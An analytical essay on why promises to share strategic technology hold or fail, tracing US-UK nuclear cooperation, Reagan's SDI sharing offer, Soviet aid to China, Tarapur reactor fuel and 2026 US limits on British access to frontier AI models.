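The new leaders renewed the promise in words that each could interpret differently, and their differences emerged when Britain wanted specific help. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, had already told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would set up a research establishment covering every aspect of atomic energy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. The British government then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American designs.

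R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later wrote in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that American officials disliked the idea of helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also objected that Article 102 of the new United Nations Charter required members to register their international agreements, and that a published atomic pact between three countries might wreck the UN's talks on international control. The British suggested recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans answered that they would have to report those too, and the negotiations broke down in April 1946.

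Attlee told Truman that Britain had given up its own project during the war and was entitled to American help in restarting it. He complained that the Americans were keen to cooperate on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less keen when Britain would benefit. Truman replied that he had never understood the memorandum to oblige the United States to provide plant designs, and that nobody had told him it did.

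On 20 April 1946, Truman turned down the exchange that Britain most wanted, before Congress had passed any law requiring him to.

### A law written without knowledge of the promise

Congress, meanwhile, mostly debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. In October 1945 Bush, Conant and Groves all testified to the House Military Affairs Committee on an early bill that many scientists thought gave the army too much influence. All three knew about the Quebec Agreement, and Bush and Conant sat on the committee it had created, but nobody told the legislators that the agreement existed.

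Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and its first version allowed generous sharing of scientific information. On 16 February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko had defected in Canada and that Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, at which Groves revealed that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

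More conservative members of Congress then rewrote the bill's tenth section and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The new text created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about designing and making nuclear weapons, whatever its source. This information was secret from the moment it existed unless the government declassified it. The section made no exception for allies, including the two that had helped produce the information.

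The Senate passed the Atomic Energy Act by a unanimous voice vote on 1 June 1946, and the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August, and it took effect at the start of 1947. The last British scientists in America lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

In American courts, the Act would have overridden either a treaty or an executive agreement, but senators would have known about a treaty. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement.

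McMahon may well have believed this, but there are reasons to doubt it. The agreement was not completely secret. In Hansard (1951), the record of the British Parliament, an MP recalls giving the House of Commons certain details of the Quebec deal on 30 October 1945, nine months before the Act passed. More tellingly, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the Act had set up to oversee the new programme, was furious when it heard an oral summary of the agreement on 12 May 1947. Its members objected to Britain's veto over the use of American bombs and pressed Truman to get rid of it. Nobody told them that the November 1945 papers had already reduced the veto to a right of consultation.

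This is imperfect evidence of what Congress would have done in 1946. The committee learned of the secret promise after four years, and may have been as angry about the secrecy as about the promise. If the administration had explained the bargain early, it might have won an exception for Britain. But Truman's administration knew about the promises, and it neither publicly asked for an exception nor honoured Attlee's reading of them.

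### Uranium buys a little sharing

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under a temporary arrangement in 1946, the two countries had split new ore equally. Arneson notes that Britain soon had far more than it needed, while the American programme ran short. By the end of 1947, Britain had more than 3,000 tons, most of it from the Belgian Congo.

The American government decided to reopen talks. Its aims, according to minutes from the Office of the Historian, were to remove misunderstandings with Britain and Canada and to get more ore for the United States. This time Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, went to Congress first. He reported in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (1947) that he had gone over the plan with the Joint Committee, including its leading sceptics, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, and that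 they were sympathetic.

The three governments reached a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement, on 7 January 1948. It cancelled the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's say over the use of the bomb. The United States got most of the available ore. In return, the three countries would exchange information in agreed areas as far as their laws allowed. According to the Office of the Historian, one of the nine areas was the design of natural uranium reactors whose power is put to use. In *Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*, Lovett was pleased that the committee's members knew about this policy, since they had not known about the earlier one.

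The modus vivendi lasted for years but led to little sharing. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, and he blamed the Atomic Energy Act. Telling Congress about the arrangement had prevented another angry discovery, but it had not given anyone in Washington a reason to share more.

### What the spies changed

In 1949 the two governments discussed a more ambitious deal, in which the Americans offered to reserve some of their bombs for Britain if it cut back its own programme. Britain refused to depend on another country for its most important weapon, then proposed a smaller version of the deal. On 2 February 1950, during the talks, the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had joined the British team at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. The talks then ended without a deal.

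The proposal to share atomic secrets with Britain was already in trouble before Fuchs's arrest. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it, as did Hickenlooper and Vandenberg. A poll in September 1949 found 72% of Americans against sharing atomic secrets with England. The arrest gave opponents a very good argument.

Nunn May's case mattered more because it became public while Congress was still working on the information section of a bill. Legislators rewrote that section after hearing about him. The 1946 ban was harder to reverse than a collapsed negotiation, which can start again the next year. The ban stayed in force until 1954, and even then Congress only loosened it.

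The timing suggests that leaks did not cause the break. The Americans cut off exchange in the winter of 1942–43, before they learned about the spies. They thought Britain had little to contribute, and they suspected that Imperial Chemical Industries, the British company whose managers helped to run the project, wanted to profit from American work. In April 1946, Truman's objections concerned what he had agreed to, and his officials' concerned the UN and the vulnerability of British plants, though the spy scandal may have weighed on them privately. Nor did the Americans wait for British security to improve before they resumed sharing. When Congress finally allowed full exchange in 1958, the record of British spying was longer than in 1946. Besides Fuchs, it included Donald Maclean, a diplomat who fled to the Soviet Union in 1951. Maclean had attended the negotiations on the modus vivendi.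 The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) list him in the committee's secretariat.

The rival explanation, that Congress wanted a monopoly regardless, fits the evidence better, but not all of it. The first McMahon bill was liberal on information. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored it in the House, argued that America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, while open research could keep the country ahead in science. Most legislators were not thinking about Britain. Officials, from Conant and Stimson in 1942 to Truman in 1946, showed a clearer wish to keep the lead. The spy scandal probably explains why the Act was so strict, but sharing had already begun to end without it.

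### How sharing returned

The Act pushed Britain into building its own bomb. Britain decided to do so in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Joint Committee saw little point in exchanging secrets with a country still years behind.

President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, disagreed. He called the 1946 Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said it made him ashamed. So a change of government could also help the receiving country, though Eisenhower could not share much on his own authority. Congress amended the Act in August 1954 to allow a wider exchange, including the sort of data Britain needed to carry American bombs in its aircraft. The two governments signed an agreement under the new rules in 1955.

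In June 1956 the two governments added another agreement, under which Britain would receive the technology for nuclear submarines. The Joint Committee questioned whether the 1954 law permitted this and whether British security was good enough. With an election coming, Eisenhower withdrew the offer. The deal failed despite a sympathetic president, a signed agreement and an amended law, because the committee did not accept that the law covered it.

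Two events in the autumn of 1957 changed the committee's mind. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans discovered that they were behind in at least one field. Six days later Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower to propose that their countries pool their resources, and by the end of October he was in Washington. The second event came on 8 November, when Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb.

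A reactor had caught fire at Windscale in north-west England on the day Macmillan wrote, and he feared that American opponents of sharing would use the accident as proof of British incompetence. He ordered officials to destroy the spare copies of the report on the fire and had the printers destroy their type. Wanting access to American secrets thus gave Britain a reason to hide an accident from the United States, a precedent that weakens the hope that technology sharing and frank warnings will go together.

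Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for a new law, and he won over Carl Durham, the chairman of the Joint Committee. Strauss, who had helped to sink the 1949 talks and now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, also changed his mind, largely through getting to know Sir Edwin Plowden, his British counterpart. In hearings in January 1958, committee members asked hard questions about the spread of nuclear weapons, but they worried less about British spies than before. The Soviet Union was apparently ahead and Britain already had the hydrogen bomb, so there seemed to be fewer secrets left to protect.

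The amendment let the United States share weapons data only with a country that had already made substantial progress on its own, and only Britain qualified. Eisenhower signed it on 2 July 1958. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, Congress approved it on 30 July, and it took effect on 4 August.

### What the 1958 agreement exchanges

The agreement covers classified information about weapons, military reactors, defence plans and the capabilities of possible enemies. The country that holds weapons information shares it only if it decides, after consulting the other, that its partner needs the information to improve its own weapons. The United States also sold Britain a complete submarine reactor and ten years' fuel for it. A 1959 amendment extended the agreement to nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons.

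Scientists from the two countries met in Washington within weeks. The Americans described nine of their weapons and the British described seven. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving, and the Atomic Energy Commission told the Joint Committee that some British advances would be useful to the United States. One British weapons scientist thought his side had gained two years' worth of knowledge. Britain also saved money, since a bomb with a warhead adapted from an American design cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the previous version.

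Most of the exchange since then has gone through joint working groups on subjects such as metallurgy, explosives and accidents. At least fifteen of these groups existed by the end of 1959. Between 2007 and 2009, staff from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment made about 2,000 visits to American nuclear sites. The two countries have also exchanged materials. From 1960 to 1979, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a small quantity of tritium, a gas used in warheads.

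The governments have amended the agreement ten times, usually to extend it by five or ten years. The 2014 extension ran to the end of 2024. In November 2024 they removed the expiry date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, so the agreement now continues indefinitely. Those transfers no longer lapse if the governments do nothing, and a leader who wants to stop them has to take a visible step.

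### Why it has lasted

The agreement had lasted through thirteen presidents by the time it was amended in 2024. The consent of Congress is part of the reason, but the modus vivendi also had the committee's support and led to little cooperation. By 1958, Britain also had useful knowledge to offer in return, which raised c in the repeated game. Britain could already build a hydrogen bomb without American help, so the United States gained less by withholding information, which lowered d.

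Britain has since become too dependent on the agreement to leave it easily. It soon lacked the resources to develop a full range of weapons by itself, and it came to rely on American missiles for its submarines, under a separate 1963 sales agreement that grew out of this one. In 1949 Britain had refused to rely on another country's bombs, but within a decade or so it accepted a good deal of reliance. The United States is less dependent, but it has received plutonium, technical ideas and, for a time, British bases for missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. A State Department review in 1985 found that the United States had benefited greatly.

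Britain's dependence also limits what it can do with American technology. The CIA noted in 1974 that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology came from the United States, and that Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission. This gives the United States some protection against Britain deliberately sharing the technology, but none against a spy like Fuchs.

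It is hard to say how much each of these factors contributed, since this is a single case and they all appeared at about the same time. They also have not protected every part of the relationship. Britain had tested its weapons underground in Nevada since 1962, but President George H. W. Bush abruptly halted the tests in October 1992. British scientists had to manage without the tests, even though the agreement remained in force.

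## Why the Soviet Union did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Britain accepted the American promises of the 1940s and later found that they guaranteed little. In the 1980s the Soviet Union rejected an American promise to share missile defence technology, so that promise was never tested.

President Ronald Reagan launched what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in a speech on 23 March 1983. The programme, which the press soon called Star Wars, researched ways to destroy nuclear missiles in flight, including from space. Until then, each superpower had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 preserved that threat by allowing each side only a small ground-based defence. A defence that only the United States had alarmed Moscow because it could help an American attack. An imperfect defence would be of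 little use against a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that the Soviets were "genuinely alarmed" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

Reagan thought he could remove this fear by giving the Soviet Union the same defence.

### What Reagan offered

Six days after the speech, Reagan told reporters that a future president could offer the Soviet Union the weapon to prove that the Soviets no longer needed their missiles. He defended the idea in an election debate in October 1984. His opponent, Walter Mondale, answered that he would not let the Soviets have the weapon.

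Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva in November 1985. Reagan proposed "open laboratories", which would let experts from each country see the other's research on missile defence. Gorbachev pointed out that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. According to the Nuclear Museum, he did not find the offer credible.

In July 1986 Reagan proposed a treaty, and he explained it in person when he met Gorbachev again at Reykjavik on 11 October. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records the terms he described. Both countries would continue their research within the limits of the ABM Treaty. A country that wanted to go beyond those limits would carry out its tests in front of the other's representatives. If the tests showed that a defence was practical, that country would be obliged to share it. The two governments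 would then have two years to negotiate the details, along with the elimination of ballistic missiles. Reagan added that a treaty signed now would bind their successors.

Reagan's offer changed over the two days. On the first morning he offered to share a working system, and in the afternoon he offered the "benefits" of strategic defence. The next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he offered research that showed defensive potential. The records of the final meeting differ slightly. In the State Department's *Cold War* (1986), Reagan says that the United States will make the defence available if the Soviet side wants it. In FBIS's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1993), an American government translation of the Soviet record, he offers to hand over the results of the research.

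Sharing the benefits of a missile defence is quite different from sharing research results or a finished system. A country can share the benefits by shooting down missiles aimed at its partner, without explaining how the defence works. A partner given research results would still have to build its own system, which might take years and more money than it had. A finished system might arrive without the knowledge needed to repair or improve it. A promise to share the "benefits" of AI is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean cheap access to a model or the ability to make one.

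The Americans also left sharing out of the texts they proposed on the last afternoon. Shultz's draft and the revised version that Reagan read out both set a timetable for cutting missiles and allowed either side to deploy defences after ten years. Negotiators could have added a duty to share later, but at that moment Gorbachev would have been agreeing in writing that the United States could deploy defences, with only a spoken promise that it would share them.

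### Gorbachev's reply

At the end of the first afternoon, Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan's offer to share seriously (National Security Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1986). He pointed out that the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said that sharing advanced technology would be a second American revolution, and that it would not happen. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought its benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

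Oil equipment was a good example. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, Reagan suspended licences for American oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union. He lifted the sanctions less than a year later, but the Soviets had seen him stop sales of fairly ordinary machinery over an unrelated dispute. The United States and its allies had also coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries since 1949.

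The comparison was not entirely fair. A government may withhold machinery to keep a rival's economy weak and still want that rival to have a missile defence, if the defence makes war less likely. Reagan made roughly this argument the next morning, when he said that the United States would share out of self-interest, because a technology available to everyone would not threaten anyone. But a missile defence would have needed advanced computers and sensors, which are useful for many other weapons and which the export restrictions were meant to keep out of Soviet hands. Reagan could hardly have kept his promise without dismantling much of that policy.

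Reagan could have made the promise a little more credible by immediately licensing some of the equipment on Gorbachev's list. That would have shown that Washington could get its own bureaucracy to approve a transfer to Moscow, which the Soviets had no reason to assume. It still would not have shown that a later president would share the best American sensors.

### Other reasons for disbelief

Reagan was due to leave office in January 1989, but the timetable under discussion ran to the end of 1996, so the presidents elected in 1988 and 1992 would have had to keep his promise. He claimed that a treaty would bind them, which was only partly true. On the last day of the talks, he pointed out that the ABM Treaty allowed a party to leave on six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001. A successor could have left a sharing treaty in the same way if it had a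 similar clause. A successor could plausibly have opposed sharing, since the Democratic candidate in 1984 had rejected it outright.

According to the State Department record, Gorbachev said that he might be unable to make the same proposals in a year or so, and Reagan replied that he was in the same position. Both meant this as a reason to settle quickly, but it was also a reason to doubt any promise that would fall due in ten years.

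The order of events was another difficulty, because the Soviet Union would receive the technology only after giving up its ballistic missiles, when it had the least left to bargain with. Reagan's plan did address the fear of a first strike, because both sides would eliminate their ballistic missiles before either deployed a defence, and a shield could not then help anyone get away with a missile attack. But the Soviet Union depended heavily on land-based missiles, and the American text eliminated all ballistic missiles while removing only half of the bomber force. (When Gorbachev objected, Reagan said he was willing to include bombers.) The United States would also spend the ten years before deployment learning how to build defences. This is an unusually pure case of the commitment problem, because the agreement itself would have created the advantage that made it tempting to break.

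Gorbachev also had no way to tell whether the Americans had shared everything. In the FBIS transcript he remarks that laboratory research is impossible to monitor. Open laboratories would have helped somewhat, but the Americans could still have chosen which rooms to show visitors. Even a complete transfer might not have been reassuring, because the people who design a defence know its weaknesses. If the Soviet Union had relied on an American design, American engineers would have been unusually well placed to defeat it.

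During the experts' overnight talks, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the proposals required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept them.

### Was Reagan sincere?

Reagan probably meant his offer to share missile defence. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of American and Soviet documents on the summit, calls it "apparently sincere". Reagan made the offer for years, in public and in private, and he was still arguing for it in September 1987 at a White House meeting with no Soviets present. He asked his advisers why the two countries could not agree to share all the information about their defences before deploying them.

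Reagan's advisers were appalled. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, did not believe the United States could ever share missile defence. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, said it would be the most massive transfer of technology the Western world had ever known, and would teach the Soviets how to counter the system. The meeting is good evidence that Reagan meant what he said and that the people who would have had to carry out his promise did not want to.

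Gorbachev could have trusted Reagan completely and still rejected the offer. Reagan's honesty was a reason to expect him to try to share the technology until he left office in January 1989. But Congress might still have refused to pay for the transfer, the armed forces might have withheld their best work, and the next president might have opposed sharing it.

Savranskaya and Blanton think that if Gorbachev had accepted, the American military and foreign policy establishment would probably have produced a "firestorm" of opposition, but that huge public support for the deal would have worked against it. This is the best argument that Gorbachev made a mistake, because a promise that both leaders had announced to the world would have been awkward to drop, and even partial sharing might have been better than none.

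To accept the offer, Gorbachev would have had to immediately give up his demand that SDI research stay in the laboratory. The promise to share would then have depended on public enthusiasm lasting until the technology was ready. Within weeks, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran hurt Reagan's popularity and forced out his national security adviser, John Poindexter. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Poindexter's replacement had no interest in the plans the two leaders had discussed for abolishing nuclear weapons.

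The summit talks broke down over whether the United States could test parts of a defence outside the laboratory during the ten years, not over disbelief about sharing. Gorbachev had also told Reagan that the Soviet Union did not intend to build a strategic defence of its own and would respond in another way. His scientists had advised him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat one cheaply, so even a believable offer to share would not have been worth much to him. He was worried about American intentions. Two days after the summit he told the Politburo of the CC CPSU (1986), the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Americans hoped to use SDI to achieve military superiority. At the same meeting Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, warned that whoever dominated space could strike first. The offer to share was supposed to calm these fears, but only someone who already had few fears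 about American intentions would have believed it.

The last missiles were due to be eliminated by the end of 1996. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for five years, and the United States had never built the shield that Reagan offered to share. The Clinton administration had ended SDI in 1993 in favour of more modest defences.

### Later attempts with Russia

The end of the Cold War removed much of the hostility behind Gorbachev's doubts, but joint work on missile defence did not become easy. This suggests that distrust was not the only obstacle.

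In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, proposed a global defence that would combine American work on SDI with Russian technology. He and President George H. W. Bush agreed in June to develop the idea as the Global Protection System. Dennis Ross of the State Department and Georgy Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, led talks on it that summer and autumn. The Bush administration also wanted to loosen the limits in the ABM Treaty, but Russia was reluctant. Bill Clinton won the November election, and his administration, which preferred to keep the treaty as it was, did not continue the talks. The two sides had not settled their main disagreement by then and might never have done so.

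A more modest project got further. In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning data from the satellites and radars that detect missile launches. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together around the clock.

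The Moscow centre never opened because the two governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax the equipment the Americans brought in, or on who would pay if someone sued over an accident during the work. There had been good reason to think the centre would work, since American and Russian officers had just run a temporary version in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000, in case the millennium computer bug caused false alarms.

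These seem trivial reasons to abandon a safeguard against accidental nuclear war, and they may not fully explain it. In 2006 the two governments settled a similar argument about liability in a programme to dispose of plutonium, and the centre still did not open. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive it, without success. Relations had worsened by then, partly because of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. I think it mattered more that neither side lost much from delay. Each had its own warning system, and they still notified each other of missile launches under a separate agreement, so nobody senior had an urgent reason to overrule the tax officials and lawyers.

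The Russian-American Observation Satellites project (RAMOS) lasted longest of the three. It began in 1992 and was to put two satellites in orbit to observe the same missile launches and the same parts of the atmosphere from different angles. Scientists from the two countries did years of joint design work and experiments. The Pentagon tried to drop the satellites in 1999, but supporters in Congress kept the project going. The US Missile Defense Agency cancelled it in 2004, before either satellite was launched. Costs had risen, and the two governments had failed for years to conclude the formal agreement that the next stage required. The agency had also shifted its focus to defences it could deploy sooner, and it did not need RAMOS, which was a research project.

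Most of Gorbachev's objections did not apply to the centre or the satellites, because neither would have required the United States to hand over a working missile defence. Both projects failed because the leaders' promises left many practical matters to settle, and officials could delay the projects indefinitely without anyone having to announce that the promises had been withdrawn.

### The Soviet promise to China

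The Soviet Union had itself broken a similar promise three decades before Reykjavik. In the New Defence Technical Accord of 15 October 1957, it promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data needed to make one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had survived an attempt to remove him that June and wanted Mao Zedong's support at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that November.

Reagan's offer would have given the Soviet Union nothing until the missile defence was developed, whereas Soviet help to China arrived in stages. The Soviet Union first agreed to supply a research reactor, then provided missiles to copy and equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In 1958 Soviet weapons designers lectured in Beijing on how a nuclear bomb worked, but the Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

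Meanwhile, the alliance was deteriorating. Mao resented Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a radio station on the Chinese coast, which he saw as attempts to control China. In August 1958 he began shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, and Khrushchev feared that China could drag him into a war with the United States. On 20 June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the sample bomb or the technical data for the time being. It cited its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests, and suggested reconsidering the matter in two years.

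In July 1960 the Soviet government announced that it was withdrawing all its experts from China, and they left within weeks. By China's count, Moscow recalled 1,390 experts and cancelled 343 contracts and supplementary contracts, along with 257 projects of scientific and technical cooperation. The Chinese Communist Party published these figures during a bitter public argument with Moscow, so it had a motive to exaggerate the damage. The Soviets did not dispute that the experts had left, but said China had made it impossible for them to work.

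Khrushchev was in power throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the Soviet reversal, and there is no sign that a leak caused it. China had changed from a useful ally into a rival that would soon be able to ignore Soviet advice, and the promised help would have sped this up. Helping China get a bomb would also have damaged Khrushchev's talks with the Americans.

Delivery in stages protected both countries to some extent. When Khrushchev changed his mind, he could still hold back the most valuable item, which would have been impossible after a single large transfer. China kept the plant, the missiles and what its scientists had learned, and finished the work alone. On 16 October 1964 it tested a bomb made with uranium from Lanzhou. The project was code-named 596 after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal.

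## How export controls cut off promised technology

New export rules can force a government to break a promise to share technology, even when its leaders still want to deliver it. The United States broke a promise to supply India with reactor fuel in this way, and in 2026 it interrupted British access to American AI models.

### Reactor fuel for India

In August 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to a power station at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay. The American company General Electric built the station's two reactors. India promised to run them only on American fuel and to accept inspections to check whether any of the fuel was going into weapons.

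India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, not from the Tarapur fuel, and American shipments to Tarapur continued. But the test persuaded many members of Congress that the rules on nuclear exports were too loose, and in March 1978 President Jimmy Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act allowed countries without recognised nuclear weapons to buy American reactor fuel only if they opened all their peaceful nuclear plants to international inspectors, and it gave existing customers two years to comply. India answered that it had accepted inspections only at Tarapur, and that one party could not add conditions to a signed agreement by passing a domestic law.

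Carter kept sending nuclear fuel to India despite the law he had signed. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports, split evenly over a shipment, and he approved it himself. In May 1980 the commissioners unanimously refused to license two more, and he overruled them. The Soviet Union had recently invaded Afghanistan, and he did not want to damage relations with India. Congress could stop the shipments only if both houses voted against them. The House rejected them 298 to 98, but the Senate allowed them 48 to 46.

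The Reagan administration wanted to avoid a dispute over every fuel shipment, but it could not simply abandon the agreement, because India argued that if the Americans stopped supplying fuel, it would no longer have to honour its own obligations. These included limits on what it did with the used fuel at Tarapur, which contained plutonium. In July 1982 Reagan and the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, agreed that France would supply the uranium instead and that inspections at Tarapur would continue. France did not yet insist on inspections at every one of a customer's plants. It supplied the station until the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, and China and Russia supplied fuel later.

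The American promise failed after about 19 years, but the station kept running. Another country could make the same fuel, and India held spent fuel that the United States wanted to keep under inspection. In 1978, as with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress passed a general rule that conflicted with a particular promise. This time the promise was public, and Congress imposed the conditions anyway.

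Even close allies have waited more than two decades for relief from American export rules. In 2000 the Clinton administration offered Britain and Australia an exemption from American arms-export licences, similar to Canada's. Congress allowed this only for countries whose own controls were about as strict as America's, and leading members of the House later objected that British and Australian controls fell short. Both countries signed treaties with the United States in 2007 to get round the problem, but the Senate took three years to approve them and companies made little use of them. After the three countries formed the AUKUS defence partnership in 2021, Congress legislated again in December 2023. The exemption took effect in September 2024, but it excludes a list of sensitive technologies. Companies still worry that harsh penalties for minor mistakes could outweigh the benefits, according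 to Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*. An exemption also permits sharing but does not require it. Sofi notes that when the Energy Department announced 24 partners in December 2025 for a programme that opens its supercomputers to AI work, all of them were American.

### The June directive

AISI had good access to American models in early June 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the government telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. By 16 June, the United States had already shown how quickly foreigners could lose access to a model.

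On 2 June the White House published the order that provides for a voluntary government preview of certain advanced models. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, so outsiders cannot tell when the American government has a claim to first access. RUSI points out that on the same day Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, including for European organisations.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June as its most powerful public model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to about 50 vetted organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. On 10 June a well-known figure posted on X what they said was a jailbreak, or a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

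Two days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive's existence and scope are therefore well established, but the explanation that the jailbreak prompted it comes mainly from Anthropic's account of officials' concerns.

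The University of Surrey describes the measure as a licence requirement, under which Anthropic needed permission to release the models to any foreign person. This fits Anthropic's description of a suspension, because an exporter without a required licence must stop.

The order restricted access by nationality, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad, which it could have done fairly easily. A Canadian engineer in Chicago lost the right to use Fable 5, while an American on holiday in Paris kept it. An AI developer does not normally know its users' citizenship. Many of its customers are companies, and it may see only that a request came from a company's account, not which employee sent it.

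Anthropic also had very little time, less than 90 minutes according to one speaker in the Lords debate. Checking the citizenship of every user at every customer would have taken weeks, and American export law allows civil penalties even for accidental violations. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to build a system for checking citizenship or to keep the models running. Switching off both models for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

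This meant the directive also hurt Americans. More than 80 cyber security leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to Computer Weekly. Foreign users gained some protection because Anthropic could not separate them from American ones. That protection may not last. National Law Review advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If many companies do this, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer people in the United States would have a reason to complain.

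Access began to return on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to its models. Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5, but the settlement gave Washington stronger priority access to later models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again.

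### Mythos 5.1

British officials took the warning seriously. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an article in the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to approved American organisations. AISI did not get the model, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI.

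Nobody has publicly explained the decision. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. This suggests that American officials had some say in who would get the model next, but not that they had told Anthropic to keep it from Britain. An unnamed government source told the Financial Times that some British officials suspected they had, but the newspaper could not confirm it.

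AISI tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release in the same month. A Cabinet Office spokesperson gave IT Pro this example when asked about Mythos 5.1. It shows that the US had not completely banned British testing at the start of September. But while India could replace American uranium with French, a safety tester has no substitute for the model it needs to test, and testing Astra reveals little about what Mythos 5.1 can do or how its safeguards fail.

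### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cyber security policy, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and another unnamed person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

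The story is fairly solid because it has sources in both governments, though neither government published the request. The companies declined to comment, and the White House did not respond. In a statement carried by Business Standard, the British government said that AISI was still working closely with the US government and leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not confirm or deny that AISI had lost access.

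The senior administration official said that reviewing every new frontier model first "has been our policy". This is compatible with AISI's testing of Astra before its public release if American testers saw the model first and finished in time. Such a policy still lets Britain test second, but a slow American review could use up the time AISI needs before release. CAISSI might well be slow, since its budget is much smaller than AISI's.

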